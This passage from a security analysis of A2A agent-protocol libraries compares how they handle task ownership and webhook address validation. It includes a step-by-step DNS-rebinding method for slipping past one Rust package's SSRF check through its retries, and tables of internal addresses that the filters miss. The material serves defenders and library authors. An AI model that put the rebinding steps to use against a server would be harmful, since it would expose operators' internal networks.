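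The developer supplies functions that decide who may read, change or create tasks, and the server calls them before each operation. If a read fails the check, the caller gets the same error as for a task that doesn't exist. This follows the ownership rule, and it covers `SendMessage`, which section 13.1 leaves out of its list. But a developer could still go wrong in several places:

- The function that approves new tasks receives the caller and the type of operation, but not the message's context ID. It therefore can't tell that the other customer is trying to enter the firm's conversation.
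- The checks run only if Java's dependency-injection system, which assembles the server's parts, creates the request handler. A developer who creates the handler by hand bypasses all of them, with no error.
- The sample code saves a task's owner with `put`, which on an ordinary Java map replaces any existing owner. kabir's test code uses the safer `putIfAbsent`. Another developer, ehsavoie, pointed out that two simultaneous requests could both find a task without an owner. Two callers should rarely compete for one new task, because the server generates a new ID for each, but the sample is what people will copy.

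Listing can also be slow. The database store fetches tasks a page at a time and tests each one until it has enough that the caller is allowed to see. If the table holds a million tasks and the firm owns five, the server tests all million trying to fill a page of 50. Filtering by owner in the database query would avoid this. Gemini Code Assist also warned that the server might reveal the unfiltered task count.

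The C# library leaves more to the developer. In its security guide, A2A Project tells developers that the library applies no authentication or authorization, doesn't tie tasks or webhooks to a caller, and doesn't check webhook addresses. It lists controls for them to build, including a test of who controls a webhook. It also warns that, unless the developer replaces the text of unexpected errors, the library returns that text to callers, and it could include database connection strings.

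Developers using the JavaScript library can add an ownership check to the task store. A change merged on December 8, 2025, *refactor: pass ServerCallContext to TaskStore* (ishymko, 2025), lets the store receive the caller's identity when it saves or loads a task. The argument that carries this identity is optional, so a store can ignore it.

According to A2A Project's *a2aproject/a2a-go v1.0.0-alpha.2*, the Go library has an option that rejects requests for features the Agent Card doesn't declare. An operator who doesn't need push notifications can use it to refuse webhook registrations. The same release added a tool for serving several tenants, but routing requests by tenant is different from checking who owns a task.

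| Library | How are task IDs made? | Are stored tasks tied to a caller? | Does it check webhook addresses? | How does it authenticate notifications? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | The server generates them | Apparently by owner, at least for webhook registrations | No validator in the notes up to 1.1.0 | Token header only, as of June 2026 |
| JavaScript | Not established | The store can receive the caller's identity; default behavior not established | Not established | Not established |
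| Java | Not established | Only if the developer adds a provider | Not established | Not established |
| Go | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| C# | The guide tells developers to use UUIDs | No | No | The developer writes the sender |
| Rust | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The Python SDK's IDs could also vary between deployments. Ecosyste.ms' *a2aproject/a2a-python issues and pull requests* includes a proposal for custom ID generators. A developer who used one to replace random UUIDs with a counter would make the IDs guessable.

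### What two Rust packages block and miss

Two independent Rust packages include senders that check webhook addresses by default: Tom F.'s *a2a-protocol-server 0.5.0* (2026) and adk-server 0.9.0, whose code is on Docs.rs. The table shows how each handles addresses that could lead to an internal machine.

| Webhook destination | a2a-protocol-server | adk-server |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0.0.12, written as a number | Blocks | Blocks |
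| 169.254.169.254, the cloud metadata address | Blocks | Allows |
| 100.64.0.0/10, the shared carrier range | Blocks | Allows |
| 0.0.0.0, which often leads to the server itself | Blocks | Allows |
| Private and link-local IPv6 addresses | Blocks | Allows |
| `::ffff:a00:c`, which means 10.0.0.12 | Allows | Allows |
| A host name that resolves to 10.0.0.12 | Blocks | Allows |
| A host name that changes to 10.0.0.12 after the check | Allows | Allows |
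| A public site that redirects to 10.0.0.12 | Doesn't follow the redirect | Follows the redirect |

adk-server makes the same mistake as Ech0, the program that accepted `10.0.0.1.nip.io`. It tests addresses written as numbers and the name `localhost`, but never looks up any other host name. A comment in the code describes the function as rejecting URLs that "resolve to" private ranges, so a developer who reads only the comment would think it handles this case. The package also uses its HTTP library's default client, which sets no overall time limit, so a hostile receiver can hold a delivery open indefinitely.

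a2a-protocol-server is much closer to the validation procedure. It looks up the host name, tests every address it finds, and refuses names ending in `.local` or `.internal`. However, it runs these tests once per notification, before the first of up to three attempts, and then lets its HTTP client look up the name again. An attacker could exploit the retries:

1. The other customer registers a plain HTTP address on its own domain, and the domain points to its own machine. The address passes the test.
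2. The server sends the first attempt to that machine, which returns an error and closes the connection.
3. The customer changes the domain's address to 10.0.0.12.
4. The server waits one second, looks up the name again and sends the second attempt to 10.0.0.12.

The customer doesn't have to win a 20-millisecond race, because they can delay each failure for up to 30 seconds, the limit for each attempt. With two slow failures and the waits of one and two seconds, the last attempt starts as much as 63 seconds after the test. If the server or its DNS resolver caches the old address for longer than that, the attack fails and the customer has to try again with another notification. Repeating the test before each attempt would shorten the gap between test and connection, but eliminating it requires connecting to the tested address.

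HTTPS would normally give some protection here, but the sender uses a basic HTTP connector that rejects HTTPS addresses by default. As written, the sender can apparently deliver only to unencrypted webhooks, so the purchasing firm's HTTPS webhook would never receive its notifications.

The package can also fail to send credentials, because it recognizes the schemes `bearer` and `basic` only in lower case. HTTP treats scheme names as case-insensitive, and the A2A specification's examples capitalize them. If the firm registers "Bearer", the package logs a warning and sends no `Authorization` header.

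Two other Rust packages, basemind and *turul-a2a 0.1.6*, also include guards against unsafe webhook addresses.

### Frameworks and a hosted platform

Some frameworks avoid the problem by leaving push notifications off. A basic server in AG2, a framework for building agents, has no push notifications until the developer supplies a store for webhook registrations, according to AG2's *tasks and push*. Developers must also extend PraisonAI's A2A server before it accepts webhooks, according to its documentation. The earlier SSRF flaw in PraisonAI was in a separate interface for running jobs.

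AG2 lets a client attach metadata to a cancellation and recommends doing so to audit who canceled a task and why. The metadata isn't reliable for identifying an intruder, because an intruder can write anything in it.

a2akit, a Python framework, turns notifications on with stricter defaults. According to a2akit's *push notifications*, it accepts only HTTPS addresses, blocks private ranges and doesn't follow redirects. A developer who needs plain HTTP for testing has to set `push_allow_http=True`. It also sends both the token header and the `Authorization` header, which the official Python library didn't do as of June.

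Pydantic's *fasta2a* describes a storage interface in which the function that loads a task takes the task's ID and an optional limit on the history, but not the caller's identity. A developer who wants to look up a task by both ID and owner has to pass the identity to the storage code some other way, or compare the owner after loading the task.

Google's hosted A2A interface requires callers to present an access token with one of two permission scopes. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the same two scopes for reading one webhook registration and for listing all of a task's registrations. Such a scope shows that an application may use the service, but by itself it doesn't distinguish between two customers whose applications have the same scope. It is not established whether Google also checks the owner of each task or the address of each webhook.

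### What the project's tests cover

The A2A project has an integration testing kit for its libraries. In early May 2026, the Python developers extended the tests they run with this kit to cover a client that reconnects to a task's stream. It is unclear whether the kit tests authorization or SSRF protection. A server that reconnects clients to the right stream could still let another customer open it.

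kabir's pull request for Java does include authorization tests. They run over JSON-RPC, plain HTTP and gRPC, and also through the layer that accepts requests in the older 0.3 format. That layer matters because a server that checked only new-style requests would still give an intruder access through the old format. But these tests use a provider that the developers wrote for the purpose, so they can't tell an operator whether a deployed server has one.

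A general ownership test would be fairly simple. The tester would create a task with one account and try every operation on it with a second account on the same server. Each attempt should fail the same way as an attempt on a random ID. The operator would have to tell the tester which accounts may share tasks, since section 13.1 lets each agent choose its own authorization model. Otherwise the test would wrongly fail a server that deliberately gives colleagues access.

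SSRF is harder to include in a conformance test. The tester would have to place a listener on the server's private network and check whether a notification reached it. Address validation is only recommended (SHOULD), so a server that sent the notification would still conform, and the kit could issue a warning but not a failure.

### The dispute over defaults

Leaving these checks to developers is easiest to justify for authorization. A library can't determine that the firm's lawyer may read the valve check, or that two accounts belong to the same company. A rule that only the creator may use a task would break legitimate sharing. The library also can't distinguish a backup machine at 10.0.0.12 from a scheduling agent that needs its notifications there. mikeas1 made this argument against pull request 895, and the C# guide also leaves these checks to developers.

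However, a library doesn't need to know every sharing arrangement to have a safe default. Once the developer has added a login, the library can restrict each task to the user who created it and let the developer widen access. It can also block webhooks to private addresses until the operator lists an exception. Strict defaults are safer because people notice when they are too strict. The lawyer gets an error or a local notification fails, and somebody fixes the setting. If the defaults are too loose, the other customer can read the report without triggering any error.

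The developers of MCP's Python library treated a similar default as a vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026) describes experimental task handlers that checked only the task ID, so any connected client could list, read or cancel another client's tasks. The flaw had a severity score of 7.6 out of 10, and version 1.27.2 fixed it. The A2A Java library's documentation describes nearly the same behavior as a default that developers must change. The cases differ in that MCP's library could have recorded the session that created each task, while an A2A library depends on the developer's login system. That is a reason for an A2A library to require a login before separating users, but once a login exists, the library should use it.

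Stricter defaults would break some existing deployments, but the project has accepted similar disruption. The first alpha release of the Python library's version 1.0 listed six breaking changes, and kabir's optional authorization for Java requires developers with custom task stores to rewrite part of them. Version 1.0 would have been a good time to change the defaults, because developers already had to revise their code.

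Built-in checks can also give false confidence, as adk-server's misleading comment shows. A developer who trusts a weak address filter may not write a better one or add a firewall, as they might if they knew the library had no filter. This is a good argument for ishymko's plan to write one validator and use it everywhere, but the private-network rule would have to be on by default.
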